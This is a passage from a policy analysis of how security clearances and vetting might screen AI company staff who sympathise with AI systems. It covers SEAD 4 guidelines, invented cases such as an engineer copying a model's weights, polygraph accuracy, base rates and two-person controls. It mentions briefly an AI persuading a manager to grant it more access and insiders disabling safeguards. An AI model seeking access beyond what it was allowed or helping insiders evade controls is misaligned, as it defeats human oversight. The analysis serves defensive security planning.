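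Government records also have gaps. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). A search of intelligence files would be most useful when the agencies already knew about the contact. But companies cannot run that search themselves, and it is the clearest benefit of government vetting. It would not require a clearance, because officials could run it for companies under the voluntary partnerships in NSPM-11.

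State law also complicates vetting. Most frontier companies have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies when an employer hires an outside firm to investigate a job applicant. As Just Security explains, the employer must describe the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing and get the applicant's written permission. The applicant can also request a copy of the report.

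These rules make sense for an ordinary job. But suppose an investigator finds that an applicant has met a suspected intelligence officer several times. If she is an agent, she learns from the report which meetings raised suspicion, and her handlers can be more careful with the next candidate.

Tom Lyons raised this problem on 22 April 2026 at *Stealth Stealing* (2026), a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing on Chinese technology theft. In his *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026), Lyons says he spent his CIA career on the capabilities and intentions of foreign adversaries. He later co-founded the 2430 Group, a nonpartisan organisation that works against economic espionage. He argued that the California law can prevent companies from checking applicants for foreign influence, because "a counterintelligence assessment is not something that should be shared with the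 employment candidate".

The law does not forbid such checks, however. A company could commission one and accept that the applicant may read the report. It could also have its own analysts do the work, since the requirements that Just Security describes concern reports from third parties. That is easier for a company that has already hired former intelligence officers. Applicants might still be able to see what the analysts found, because California's general privacy law has since 2023 given applicants and employees a right, with exceptions, to see personal information that a large company holds about them. Thiergart and colleagues list both California laws, and an Illinois law on biometric data such as fingerprints, as possible obstacles to monitoring staff.

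Federal vetting help could avoid some of this, since the company would receive only a recommendation. Just Security also suggests that Congress override the state procedures, but only for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs. A definition that covered just the few dozen people who can copy weights would be easy to defend, but one that covered anybody with access to an internal model could include most of a company.

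Both remedies face a serious privacy objection. People have a right to see these reports because investigators make mistakes, such as confusing two people with the same name. An applicant who never sees her report cannot correct it and may not know why the company rejected her. The burden would fall mainly on people with family abroad, who have more foreign contacts for an investigator to misread. If several companies used the same investigator, one mistake could keep an applicant out of much of the industry.

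Contractor staff facing denial of a government clearance normally receive a written statement of reasons, as detailed as security allows, and can ask for a hearing. These rights date back to the order Eisenhower issued after *Greene v. McElroy*. An override that let companies hide their findings without offering similar rights would give a rejected AI engineer less protection than a rejected applicant for a Top Secret clearance. Congress could reduce the unfairness by requiring a summary of the concern and a review by someone outside the company who can see the full file.

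## Whether the clearance rules count sympathy for AI as a risk

Government investigators can find things that a company cannot, but a finding only matters if the rules make it a reason to deny a clearance. Under SEAD 4, an adjudicator who knew everything a researcher believed about AI would have very little basis for denying her a clearance over an opinion alone. If she had already broken a company's access rules, he would have ample grounds to deny it, whatever her reasons. The decision is harder when a researcher hasn't broken any rules but says she might.

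SEAD 4 dates from 2017 and does not mention AI. Its guidelines are still in use. In August 2026, administrative judge Cefola decided a contractor's case under Guidelines B and C (*ISCR Case No. 25-00848*).

### What each guideline requires

Seven of the guidelines could plausibly matter for an employee who sides with an AI system.

| Guideline | What its conditions cover | Would it apply to a lone sympathiser? |
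|---|---|---|
| A, Allegiance | Sabotage, espionage, treason, terrorism or sedition against the United States, and sympathy with people who use force or illegal means for certain ends | Only if she supports such acts |
| B, Foreign Influence | Ties that give someone abroad a hold over her | Only if a foreign contact is using her |
| C, Foreign Preference | Acts that favour a foreign country | No |
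| E, Personal Conduct | Dishonesty, rule-breaking, poor judgement | Yes |
| K, Handling Protected Information | Careless or deliberate misuse of classified, sensitive or proprietary information | Yes, once she has misused some |
| L, Outside Activities | Outside work that conflicts with security duties | Sometimes, through an advocacy group |
| M, Use of Information Technology | Unauthorised access to systems, or changes to them | Yes, once she has done it |

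Guideline A looks the most relevant, because it uses the word "sympathy". An adjudicator can count it as a risk if someone sympathises with people who are committing sabotage or the other listed crimes against the United States. The same applies to sympathy with "persons or organizations" that use force, or any illegal or unconstitutional means, to overthrow or influence a government, stop officials from doing their jobs, take revenge for wrongs by the government, or stop other people from exercising their legal rights. US law does not treat an AI system as a person or an organisation, so sympathy with the system itself falls outside these conditions.

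Sympathy with people who free AI systems would count only if those people had one of those purposes. A group that stole weights to force Congress to recognise AI rights would qualify, because it would be using illegal means to influence the government. A group that stole them only to save a model from deletion would be harder to include. An adjudicator could argue that the thieves stopped a company from exercising its property rights, but that is a strained reading.

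Guideline A's opening statement is a little wider, because it mentions breaking a US law in a way that harms "stated U.S. interests". NSPM-11 offers companies help with security, so an official might say that anyone who steals weights harms such an interest. But the statement still applies only if the person broke a law. Henderson (2019), a clearance specialist, reads Guideline A as covering unlawful speech and involvement in unlawful action. He thinks most of what people would call allegiance problems belongs under Guidelines B and C.

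Those two guidelines deal almost entirely with foreign countries. Only one of Guideline B's nine conditions lacks the word "foreign". It covers counterintelligence information that someone's access may involve "unacceptable risk to national security". Because it comes under a guideline about foreign contacts, an official who used it against an engineer with no foreign ties would have a weak case. Another condition covers signs that foreign nationals are trying to make a person easier to manipulate. It applies even if the person doesn't know who they are, so it would cover an engineer approached by a foreign agent posing as an AI welfare campaigner.

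Guidelines E, K and M can apply even when no foreign power or violence is involved. Guideline K covers proprietary information as well as government secrets, so it can apply to a company's unclassified model weights. Guideline M covers unauthorised changes to a system or its data, which would include switching off a safeguard or altering the results of a safety test. An engineer who only kept quiet about a model's misbehaviour would not fall under M, though an official might treat her silence as dishonesty under E. A company that adapts SEAD 4 for its own checks would learn more about a sympathiser from these three guidelines than from the foreign and financial ones that Just Security picked out.

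Guideline L covers paid or volunteer service with any organisation, even a domestic one, that analyses, discusses or publishes material on "protected technology", a term SEAD 4 does not define. An engineer who volunteers for an AI welfare group might therefore have to report that work. If the security office finds no conflict with her duties, that can resolve the concern.

### What the questionnaire asks about associations

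Section 29 of the SF-86 covers an applicant's associations. Murphy (2019), in *ISCR Case No. 16-03256*, quotes an item on membership of an organisation "dedicated to the use of violence or force to overthrow the United States Government". ClearanceJobs (2020) quotes another, about any organisation that "advocates or practices commission of acts of force or violence" to discourage people from exercising their rights. It also includes the words "with the specific intent to further such action". A third item, quoted in ClearanceJobs Blog's *A DOHA Appeal Involving Rarely Used Allegiance Guideline*, reads: "Have you EVER associated with anyone involved in activities to further terrorism?"

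A sympathiser could truthfully answer no to all three items. The first two require both a group and violence, and an engineer copying a file alone involves neither. The third covers looser contacts, but only with people involved in terrorism. A successionist who hopes AI will eventually replace human institutions is, in a sense, looking forward to the end of the US government. She could still answer no, because the item on overthrow concerns organisations that use force.

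Another part of the form asks about unauthorised use of computer systems in the past seven years. Somebody who had copied weights without permission in that period would have to admit it or commit a crime by lying.

An investigator could also ask about loyalty to AI in an interview. Under Guideline E, an applicant who refuses to answer a lawful question truthfully will normally be denied a clearance. However, the rules give officials little guidance on what to do with an honest answer.

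### How judges have treated extreme opinions

The Pentagon's hearings office decides clearance cases for contractor staff who do classified work for the department, according to the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *Industrial Security Program* page. Its decisions are the closest guide to how an AI company's engineer would fare, though one judge's decision does not bind other judges. Few of them concern allegiance, which falls under Guideline A. A ClearanceJobs Blog writer had seen that guideline used in fewer than a handful of denials, and ClearanceJobs Blog's *Contractor Overcomes QAnon and Three-Percenter Concerns to Get Clearance* counted only two allegiance cases in 2023.

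Murphy ruled on a man who had joined a white supremacist group in 2000 and become its vice-president and treasurer in 2012. The government argued that the group advocated sedition, and cited a website that called the US government a "malignant monster". Murphy did not accept this argument. The case involved no foreign country, and the group's demands, though abhorrent, were vague and came with no plan of action. The man testified that the group expelled members who broke the law, and the government had no evidence that any members had broken it. Murphy added that he might have decided differently if members had committed violence or other crimes.

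The man still lost under Guideline E. No rule forbids membership of such a group, but Murphy held that leading one cast doubt on the man's judgement. Murphy also counted against him an old felony conviction for defacing a Black church, and gave particular weight to his lack of candour. The man admitted that in 2000 he had delayed applying for membership until after a security interview so that he could truthfully say he was not a member.

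The other detailed case, *ISCR Case No. 22-00849* (Loughran, 2023), granted a clearance to a contractor who had put two stickers on his car while working at a US base abroad. One showed a symbol of the Three Percenters, a name some anti-government militias use. The other was for QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret cabal of child abusers. He had also used his government account to email QAnon material to three federal employees.

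Loughran found no allegiance concern in the first sticker, because the man belonged to no militia and had not understood what the symbol meant. He took the man's interest in QAnon more seriously. He did not believe that the man supported violence, but thought this interest had "brought him into association with those who did", which was enough to raise a concern under Guideline A. The man overcame that concern because his interest was limited and he had given it up. By then a commander had given him a ten-year ban from US bases in that country, and he had lost his job and, by his own estimate, about $100,000.

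A judge has also used Guideline A against someone with no apparent ideology. According to ClearanceJobs Blog, a contractor took four payments of $15,000 into his bank account for a stranger and passed most of the money on. He realised this was money laundering but carried on because it paid. He first told an investigator that the Secret Service had traced the money to ISIS, then changed his story. The judge ruled against him on allegiance and personal conduct.

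These decisions mostly favor a researcher who has unusual opinions about AI but no violent associates. The QAnon ruling could still hurt her if somebody carried out an attack in the name of freeing AI, because an adjudicator might then treat people who had read and shared the same material as the attacker's associates. SEAD 4 excuses an association that arose from "curiosity or academic interest" only if it was also brief, so someone who had studied AI welfare for ten years could not use that excuse. She would have to show either that she had not known of any unlawful aims and had cut her ties when she learned of them, or that the association was too old or unusual to matter now.

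### Three invented researchers

Anna, Beth and Clara work at an AI company with a classified contract, and each needs a clearance to work on it.

Anna has published an essay arguing that AI should eventually succeed humanity and that people should welcome this. Guideline A does not apply, because she favours no other country and advocates no crime. Guideline L might apply if she wrote the essay for an organisation that publishes on protected technology, but she can deal with that by reporting the work. Guideline E covers conduct that could expose someone to blackmail because it would damage their reputation if it became known, but Anna published the essay under her own name, so nobody can blackmail her by threatening to reveal it.

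If nothing else is wrong, the adjudicator should grant Anna the clearance. An official could still say that her essay shows poor judgement, but Murphy's finding rested on years of involvement, a felony and repeated evasions, and Anna has only written an essay. If the adjudicator refused, he could not point to any specific disqualifying condition that she met, and a judge would probably disagree with him at a hearing. The case for granting it would change if the essay urged readers to sabotage government systems.

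Beth has published nothing and broken no rules. She has told a friend that she would release a model if she believed it was suffering, and she confirms this when an investigator asks. Guidelines K and M do not apply, because their conditions cover things a person has already done or tried to do. Guideline A also fits poorly, because releasing a company's model is not in itself an act against the United States.

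SEAD 4 expressly treats a stated intention as a concern only when applicants say they will keep misusing drugs or declare that they intend to renounce US citizenship. It has no similar condition for people who say they would break their employer's security rules.

The adjudicator would have to rely on a catch-all condition in Guideline E, which covers adverse information that no other guideline mentions if it helps show that someone is unwilling to follow rules. SEAD 4 says such information may not be enough by itself to deny a clearance, but it tells officials to resolve any doubt in favour of national security.

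He could therefore lawfully refuse Beth, approve her with a warning, or approve her on condition that she accepts extra monitoring or limits on her access. If she was answering a thought experiment over dinner, and would take any real worry to her managers first, the remark is weak evidence of how she would treat a classified file. It is strong evidence if she has already picked out a server. In either case, lying would have been worse for her under the rules.

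Clara believed that a model due for deletion was suffering, so she used a colleague's login to copy it to a private server. Guideline K applies because she stored proprietary information in an unauthorised place, and Guideline M applies because she entered a system without permission. If she signed the company's confidentiality terms as a condition of her job, breaking them is a concern under Guideline E. Guideline J, on criminal conduct, may also apply, even if nobody prosecuted her.

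Clara's motive is one of the nine factors the adjudicator must weigh. She took no money and served no foreign government, which helps her. But someone who acted on conviction may well do so again, and the likelihood of a repeat is another factor. She cannot claim that she copied the model by accident or did not know the rules. She could point to the time that has passed, to having reported herself, or to a better attitude towards security since she was caught, though she will struggle to show a better attitude if she still thinks she was right.

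An adjudicator would almost certainly refuse Clara a clearance soon after the event, and could do so without considering whether a model can suffer. After many years of good conduct, an adjudicator could grant her one.

### Whether to add a criterion about AI

The Director of National Intelligence could add a criterion about AI to SEAD 4 without a new law. The main reason to add one is to cover people like Beth. A narrow criterion, modelled on the drug guideline, could treat it as a concern if an applicant expressed an intention to copy, release or alter an AI model without authorisation, or would not clearly commit not to. This would apply to Beth but not to Anna. The existing rules already count Clara's conduct against her.

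Supporters could argue that a criterion like this would also be fairer. Beth's case now depends on how one official reads a catch-all, and she had no warning that a remark about AI could matter. A written rule would give applicants notice and give investigators a reason to ask everyone the same question. It would also fill a gap in Guideline A, under which putting another country's interests above those of the United States counts against an applicant, but which does not mention putting an AI system's interests above those of every country.

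The case against counting sympathy for AI as a risk is strongest when the criterion is worded broadly. If it covered anyone who "sympathises with AI systems against human interests", an official could reasonably apply it to an engineer who argues in a meeting against deleting a model, or to one who declines to run an experiment she considers cruel, because both have taken the model's side against their managers. Neither has weakened human control, since both left the decision to the people responsible for it. A less scrupulous official could also use the wording against critics of the government.

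A broad criterion would also cover people whose job is to think about AI welfare. Anthropic has employed a researcher on model welfare since 2024, and in 2025 it gave some of its models the ability to end abusive conversations. Staff who worked on that change acted out of concern for the models, openly and with their employer's approval. An adjudicator with no background in AI might not see how they differ from Clara.

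A broad rule would hurt Anna most, because her opinion is public and is weak evidence of whether she would break rules. The First Amendment protects her right to hold and publish it, although Murphy notes that nobody has a constitutional right to a clearance, citing the Supreme Court in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). A criterion based on belief alone would still invite a court challenge, and one based on conduct or a stated intention would be easier to defend.

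People would also adapt to a rule about opinions. The man in Murphy's case postponed joining his group, and a researcher could just as easily postpone an essay until she had her clearance.

Even the narrow criterion would catch some people who pose little danger. Many decent people would say, in the abstract, that they would break a rule to stop terrible suffering. SEAD 4 has no special criterion for people who would free a monkey from a cruel laboratory, though their attitude is much the same as Beth's. Supporters can reply that a released model could do far more harm than a monkey and can't be recovered once copies have spread. That is a good reply for the few people who can copy weights, but a much weaker one for everyone else at the company.

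A company could get much of the benefit without any change to SEAD 4. It could require everyone with access to weights to promise in writing not to copy, release or alter a model without authorisation, whatever they come to believe about its welfare. It could also name someone they can go to with concerns about a model's welfare. Guideline E already covers broken written commitments to an employer, so a breach would count against the person in any clearance decision. Beth would have to decide whether she could honestly sign, but nobody would need to ask whether she thinks models can suffer.

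## Whether an investigation would find sympathy for AI

If the Director of National Intelligence added the narrow criterion about AI to SEAD 4, an adjudicator would have a clear reason to refuse a clearance to Beth, who said she would release a model she believed was suffering. But the adjudicator would know about her intention only because she admitted it. Another applicant with the same intention could keep quiet, and the government would have to find out some other way.

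Sympathy for AI is harder for an investigator to detect than an unpaid debt. It is legal, so no court or police force keeps a record of it. People at AI companies often discuss whether models can suffer, so an engineer who raises the subject doesn't stand out. She may also develop this sympathy years after her investigation ends.

### What each source could reveal

| Source | Conviction she states openly | Conviction she hides | Conviction she forms after joining |
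|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire and interview | Yes, if someone asks | No | Only at the next update, if she admits it |
| Referees and colleagues | Yes | Only if she has confided in one of them | Only if someone notices and reports it |
| Criminal, financial and travel records | No | No | No |
| Public social media | Yes | Only if investigators can identify an anonymous account | Only if somebody keeps searching |
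| Polygraph, where agencies use it | Adds little | Uncertain | Only if she takes another test |

Much of the evidence on these sources comes from *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a study of 209 Americans who spied or committed related offences. Herbig did the study for PERSEREC, a Defense Department research centre.

The SF-86's current questions would miss a lone sympathiser, but officials could add a question about AI. Prosecutors could rarely prove that an answer was false, because they would have to show what the applicant intended on the day she signed, and she may never have written that down. The question would mostly identify people who answered honestly. They are probably less dangerous than those who lied, since they have given the government a chance to stop them.

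An investigator can learn more about a person's opinions from referees and colleagues than from any database. Interviews with an engineer's teammates might easily reveal that she objects to deleting models, although teammates who share her view may not think to mention it. The investigator would then have to work out whether she would act on her objection, which her teammates may not know.

Colleagues are also the people most likely to notice a change after she joins, but they often don't report what they see. Herbig describes a 1994 national poll in which respondents split evenly on whether people who see someone break security rules should report it at once or first advise the person to stop. Cleared staff must report such behaviour, yet PERSEREC's researchers described the rate of reporting as extremely low. In later focus groups, cleared staff said they would report something serious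 and plainly related to security, such as a colleague who kept classified papers at home. An engineer's colleagues would presumably report her for copying weights to her own laptop, but they are much less likely to report her for saying that a model seems unhappy.

Even obvious warning signs can go unreported. In April 2023 the FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman who had posted classified documents in an online chat group. Air Force investigators later found that members of his unit had seen him taking notes on intelligence he didn't need for his job. Some kept the full details from security officials because they feared an overreaction.

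Records are most useful against people who spy for money. A third of the 209 people in Herbig's study reportedly had trouble with debt before they began spying, and about a fifth showed unexplained wealth while they were spying. These are minimum figures, since the public sources often omit financial details. A sympathiser who acts alone has nobody paying her and no reason to travel, so her bank statements would look like everyone else's. Investigators also cannot count on a visible change in behaviour, since Herbig found reports of radically different behaviour before the spying began for only 16 of the 209.

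Under a 2016 directive, investigators can search an applicant's public social media but may not ask for passwords or try to get into private accounts. They would easily find Anna's essay welcoming AI as humanity's successor. The search would therefore work best on someone who is not the problem, while a more cautious person could post under a false name or not at all.

AI companies can log what their staff type into internal models, a source that ordinary clearance investigators lack. An engineer who has grown attached to a model may well have told it so. Herbig describes a 2013 project in which researchers tried to identify risky employees by developing scales for negative sentiment and insider risk and applying them to archived emails. But the researchers were looking for angry employees, and an engineer who cares about a model may be happy in her job. If a company searched its logs for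 affection instead, it would flag many people who were only being polite to a chatbot.

### The polygraph

Some agencies also give applicants a polygraph test, in which an examiner asks questions while instruments record breathing, sweating and blood pressure. AI companies could not easily copy this, because a 1988 federal law bars most private employers from testing staff or applicants.

The best-known review of the evidence on polygraphs is *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), by a committee of the US National Research Council. It examined 57 studies, most of which tested people about a specific event, such as a staged theft. In these studies, polygraphs separated liars from truthful people much better than chance, but far from perfectly. The committee expected lower accuracy in staff screening, where the examiner asks general questions and doesn't know what, if anything, a person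 is hiding.

To show what this means in practice, the committee imagined 10,000 employees, of whom 10 are spies. It gave the test an accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, and thought that real screening would do worse. The results depend on how suspicious someone's responses must be before she fails:

| Setting | Spies who fail | Innocent people who fail | Spies who pass |
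|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| Set to spare most innocent people | 2 | 39 | 8 |

With the first setting, about 200 innocent people fail for every spy. With the second, far fewer innocent people fail, but most of the spies keep their jobs. The committee concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on when screening their employees.

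A sympathiser would be harder to test than these imaginary spies, who have all done something they need to conceal. Examiners in security cases usually ask about acts such as espionage, sabotage and unauthorised disclosure, and Beth could truthfully deny them all. If an examiner asked whether she would ever release a model, she would have to predict her own behaviour in a situation she has never faced. Even a perfect lie detector could only establish what she believes she would do.

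Preparation may also help someone pass a polygraph. Ana Montes, the Cuban spy in US intelligence, went to Cuba in 1985 for training that included practice polygraphs, according to Herbig. She passed a real one in 1994 and kept spying until her arrest in 2001. We can't know whether she passed because of the training, but her case shows that passing is poor evidence of loyalty.

Polygraphs sometimes catch spies. The CIA officer Harold Nicholson failed a routine test in October 1995, about 16 months after he began selling secrets to Russia. Investigators then looked into his travel and finances, and the authorities arrested him in November 1996. However, Nicholson had taken money and met foreign handlers, which left evidence for investigators to find. If Beth failed a test, they would find no such payments or meetings.

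### What studies of American spies show

Most of Herbig's 209 people had been convicted of espionage or a related crime. She also included some whom the government could not convict, for instance because they defected or killed themselves first. Her tables show that 138 held a clearance when they began to spy, 62 did not, and the status of the other nine is unknown. Of the 62, 21 relied on an accomplice with access to classified information, and another 10 relied on their memory of secrets they had once been allowed to see.

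About two-thirds had therefore been vetted and approved. The failure rate of clearances is much lower, because millions of people hold one and very few of them spy. People with access to secrets also have more to sell, so cleared staff would make up a large share of known spies even if vetting worked well. Nobody can count the people who would have spied if investigators hadn't kept them out.

It is harder to say how many of the 138 turned after being vetted. Some had bad intentions from the start. Walter Kendall Myers, for example, agreed to work for Cuba and then looked for a government job on his handler's instructions. He later got a Top Secret clearance at the State Department.

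But most insiders seem to turn later. *A Guide to the Psychology of Espionage* (2014) says that recruits who hide an intention to spy are less common than people who later find themselves in circumstances that make spying look reasonable. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk*, also say that most known insiders become active after they join, though they give no percentage. Herbig's data on age fit this, since just over half of those who began spying in 1990 or later were at least 40. Many had presumably worked for years without spying, although some may have entered sensitive work late.

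Chelsea Manning's case clearly shows that a conviction can form on the job. In 2010, as an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, she gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of classified documents. She later said that material she saw in her work there had disturbed her. An investigator who interviewed her before she deployed could not have found this reaction, because she had not yet seen the material. Similarly, the access an AI company gives an engineer may convince her that a model is suffering.

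#### Spies who acted for a cause

Sympathy for AI comes closest to the motive Herbig calls divided loyalties, which covers people who put another country or cause before the United States. In principle, that cause could be the welfare of AI systems. Divided loyalties were the only or main motive for 18 per cent of those who began spying in the 1980s and 35 per cent of those who began from 1990 onwards. In the later group, they were almost as common a motive as money, which accounted for 37 per cent.

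Those figures could easily mislead when applied to AI. Part of the rise comes from Herbig counting more kinds of offence, such as breaches of export law, and many of the people counted had ties to a foreign country. Spying for an idea alone is a narrower category. War on the Rocks' *The Big Breach* says that hundreds of Americans spied for the Soviet Union between the 1930s and 1945 because they thought communism offered humanity a brighter future, but that ideological spies have been rare since the late 1970s. A period with few cases may therefore be followed by one with many. If many people came to believe that AI systems were being wronged, the number willing to break the law for them could grow quickly, as it did with communism.

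#### How the authorities caught them

Surveillance and tips account for about three-fifths of the known methods of detection in Herbig's study. Others include confessions, telephone taps and offers to sell secrets to undercover agents. Herbig does not list routine reinvestigations, but they may have helped in some cases, because the authorities often conceal how an inquiry began.

Many of these methods work because a spy has to deal with another person. The FBI can watch an embassy or pose as a foreign buyer. It has no obvious equivalent for catching an engineer who wants to copy a model to her own server and tell nobody.

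PERSEREC broadened its research with *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019), which covers people who deliberately removed Defense Department material without permission, whether or not it was classified. According to the Pentagon's Office of People Analytics (OPA), the researchers collected information on 392 variables across 83 cases, looking for behaviour that preceded an arrest. With so many variables and so few cases, some patterns will appear by chance.

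All 83 had been convicted or had pleaded guilty. Even if most of them had been in debt, for example, an employer would need to know how many honest employees are also in debt before treating debt as a warning sign. PERSEREC closed in October 2024, according to OPA's *Personnel Security* page, so another study in the series looks unlikely.

Refusal rates can't establish whether an investigation would find sympathy for AI. If 98 per cent of cases ended favourably, as they do for government clearances, a company with 3,000 staff would lose about 60 people. Most would presumably have problems with money, drugs or honesty, and the refusal rate does not show whether any of them would have betrayed their employer.

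In a broader review of the field, Martin and Mercer say that much of personnel security rests on custom and limited evidence, and that practitioners still lack reliable ways to predict who will become an insider threat. This applies to every motive, including those investigators have studied for decades. Sympathy for AI is a new motive with no confirmed cases to learn from.

### A worked example with invented numbers

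Even a fairly good investigation would struggle if very few people were willing to act. In an example with invented numbers, an AI company has 3,000 staff, and 30 of them (1 per cent) would help an AI system against the company if they thought it necessary. Investigators detect 30 per cent of those 30 people and wrongly flag 5 per cent of the other staff.

They would correctly flag 9 of the 30 willing people (30 per cent) and wrongly flag about 149 of the other 2,970 (5 per cent). Only about 6 per cent of the roughly 158 flags would be right, and 21 willing people would pass.

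In general, if *p* is the share of staff who are willing to act, *d* the share of them whom investigators detect, and *f* the share of other staff whom they wrongly flag, then the share of flags that are right is:

*pd* ÷ (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When *p* is very small, the second part of the bottom line dominates, because almost everyone who can be flagged is innocent. Changing one or two inputs at a time shows how much each of them matters:

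| Invented case | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right | Willing people missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 9 | 149 | 6% | 21 |
| Only 3 people are willing | 1 | 150 | 0.6% | 2 |
| 150 people are willing | 45 | 143 | 24% | 105 |
| Investigators detect 80% | 24 | 149 | 14% | 6 |
| They wrongly flag only 1% | 9 | 30 | 23% | 21 |
| They detect 80% but wrongly flag 16% | 24 | 475 | 5% | 6 |

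The last row uses roughly the rates from the committee's polygraph example, with the test set to catch most spies. Reducing false alarms raises the share of correct flags more than improving detection does, but it doesn't help investigators find the people they miss. With the starting numbers, investigators could wrongly flag at most about 0.3 per cent of innocent staff for half their flags to be right.

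No published study appears to have measured how many AI staff would act in this way, so nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. A survey would not settle the question, because respondents would have the same reasons as applicants to hide their intentions. The detection and false-alarm rates are guesses too. To measure them, researchers would need a group of people whose real intentions they already knew.

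A supporter of vetting could fairly say that a 6 per cent success rate has some use. Any given employee has a 1 per cent chance of being willing to act, so a flagged employee is six times as likely to be willing. That might justify a conversation, or closer monitoring of a few people who can copy weights, but hardly dismissal, because about 94 per cent of the people dismissed would be innocent.

A clean result is much less informative. Of the roughly 2,840 people who pass, 21 are still willing to act, so passing lowers the chance that a given colleague is a risk from 1 per cent to about 0.7 per cent. A company that relaxed its other controls because everyone had a clearance would therefore probably make itself less safe.

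Investigators could also recheck everyone they flagged. If the second check had the same error rates and was independent of the first, about 27 per cent of the remaining flags would be right, but only about 3 of the 30 willing people would still be flagged. Real checks are also not independent, since someone who hides her views from one interviewer will probably hide them from the next.

### Deterrence and the case against ordinary spies

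Vetting may deter people whom it would never detect. An applicant who plans to help an AI system might avoid a job that involves a long questionnaire, a polygraph and years of monitoring. The polygraph committee accepted that testing could deter some people and lead others to confess, even if the test was not very accurate. Deterrence is hard to measure because there is usually no record of the people who were deterred. It is also weaker for someone who comes to sympathize with AI after completing the questionnaire.

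Criminal penalties also deter people. Of the 66 people in Herbig's most recent group whose sentences are known, 63 went to prison. The risk of prison would stop many who feel sorry for a model, since most people won't give up years of freedom for a cause.

The threat of punishment didn't stop Kendall Myers and his wife Gwendolyn, who spied for Cuba for three decades without pay. He received a life sentence, and the judge noted that neither showed remorse. Someone who believes she is saving a conscious being from death might feel no remorse either. A clearance also adds little to the penalty for stealing model weights unless the weights are classified.

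Continuous vetting deals better with changes after hiring, but only if those changes appear in records. In *Closing Insider Threat Gaps*, MacGlashing discusses Joseph Schmidt, a former Army sergeant who pleaded guilty in June 2025 to attempting to give military secrets to China. He had passed his original screening and contacted Chinese representatives only after he left the Army. MacGlashing has an interest in recommending closer monitoring, because she works for a company that sells tracking software for cleared staff. Yet she concedes that even continuous vetting is not designed to catch someone like Schmidt, who no longer had an employer to watch him. A researcher who left an AI company knowing its methods would be in the same position.

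The government's continuous vetting system is also unfinished. MacGlashing reports that the Pentagon expected to complete the computer system behind it in 2019, and now aims for a full transition by the end of fiscal year 2028. The delay is not a reason to abandon the idea, but even when the system is complete, its automated checks will still look for arrests, debts and foreign travel, and a change in an employee's views about AI involves none of these.

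The best argument for vetting is that it may catch ordinary spies, even if it never finds a sympathiser. Herbig found that 41 per cent of people who began spying from 1990 onwards were recruited, always by a foreign intelligence service, a friend or a relative. An investigator might find such a relationship. But the other 59 per cent volunteered, so there may have been no suspicious contact to find until they had already decided to spy.

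An investigation might also stop a sympathiser by accident, if a check of her contacts exposed a foreign agent secretly using her. That would protect the weights without anybody judging her beliefs. But supporters who want vetting mainly to stop foreign spies should say so, and not promise that it will also identify people loyal to an AI.

### Measures that do not depend on reading beliefs

A company can make it harder for anyone to act alone, whatever they believe. The simplest way is to give fewer people sensitive access. Suppose again that 1 per cent of staff are willing to help an AI system. A group of 3,000 people with access would include about 30 of them, while a group of 50 would have about a 40 per cent chance of including at least one.

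The 1 per cent figure is still invented, and a small team may not resemble the rest of the company. People who work most closely with a model might be more likely to sympathise with it. Whatever the true share, giving fewer people access leaves fewer opportunities for misuse. With the error rates from the worked example, investigators would also wrongly flag only two or three people in a group of 50, few enough for the company to examine each case carefully.

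Requiring two people to approve an action helps in a different way. If the company assigns the second person at random, an employee who is willing to help has only about a 1 per cent chance of being paired with someone else who is. Letting staff choose their own approvers loses much of this benefit, because friends often share opinions. If a fifth of her friends were willing, picking one of them at random would raise her chances to 20 per cent.

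Edward Snowden copied a vast number of National Security Agency files while working as a contractor. As a systems administrator, he had broad access and could use it without a colleague's help. After his disclosures in 2013, the agency's director told Congress that it would introduce a two-person rule for administrators. The rule did not require the agency to decide which other administrators might share Snowden's views.

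These measures have weaknesses too. Martin and Mercer point out that a determined insider can usually find a way around access controls. People also tend to accumulate permissions, because nobody cancels the old ones when they change jobs. Martin and Mercer warn that an AI system might persuade a manager to give it more access by claiming that it can't do its work otherwise. A manager who already sympathised with the system would be easy to persuade, so a manager's approval alone should not be enough.

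Two-person approval also depends on the approver paying attention. If she handles 40 routine requests a day, she may not read every one. A sympathiser could hide a change to a safeguard inside a much larger piece of code, or give an honest colleague a false reason for it. The approver needs enough time and technical knowledge to refuse a request, and a manager who won't punish her for the delay.

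Limits on access are least effective against someone who fails to act. An engineer who notices that a model is misbehaving and says nothing needs no extra permission and no partner. The company could have a second team repeat important safety tests without knowing the first team's results. A sympathiser could still stay silent, but her silence would matter less if the second team was likely to find the same problem.

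Vetting and access limits can support each other, especially when the check is basic. MacGlashing describes how Opexus, a government contractor, hired twin brothers as engineers despite an old federal conviction for wire fraud and hacking the State Department. When Opexus met with them to dismiss them in February 2025, one brother still had access and deleted at least 33 federal databases. An ordinary criminal record check would have warned Opexus before it hired them. Cutting off their access before the meeting would have prevented the deletions, whatever their motives.

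## What a clearance requirement would cost in talent and time

A clearance requirement would shut out many researchers before anyone had investigated them, because only US citizens can hold a clearance. That rule comes from *Executive Order 12968* (1995), so a president could change it without Congress. Immigrants who become citizens qualify, but most permanent residents must wait five years before they can apply for citizenship, and many engineers from India and China first wait years for permanent residence.

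### An exception for rare skills

A non-citizen can sometimes get a Limited Access Authorization (LAA), which Harris and Harris want to expand. The executive order allows it when an agency needs a non-citizen's special expertise for a particular project. She can see only information the United States would be willing to release to her country, and investigators must be able to examine the past ten years of her life.

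The contractor rules in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations) are stricter. Non-citizens can get an LAA only in "rare circumstances," when a specific government contract urgently needs their unusual skills and no suitable citizen is readily available. An LAA never covers Top Secret information, intelligence or nuclear weapons data. Non-citizens also cannot get temporary access while they wait.

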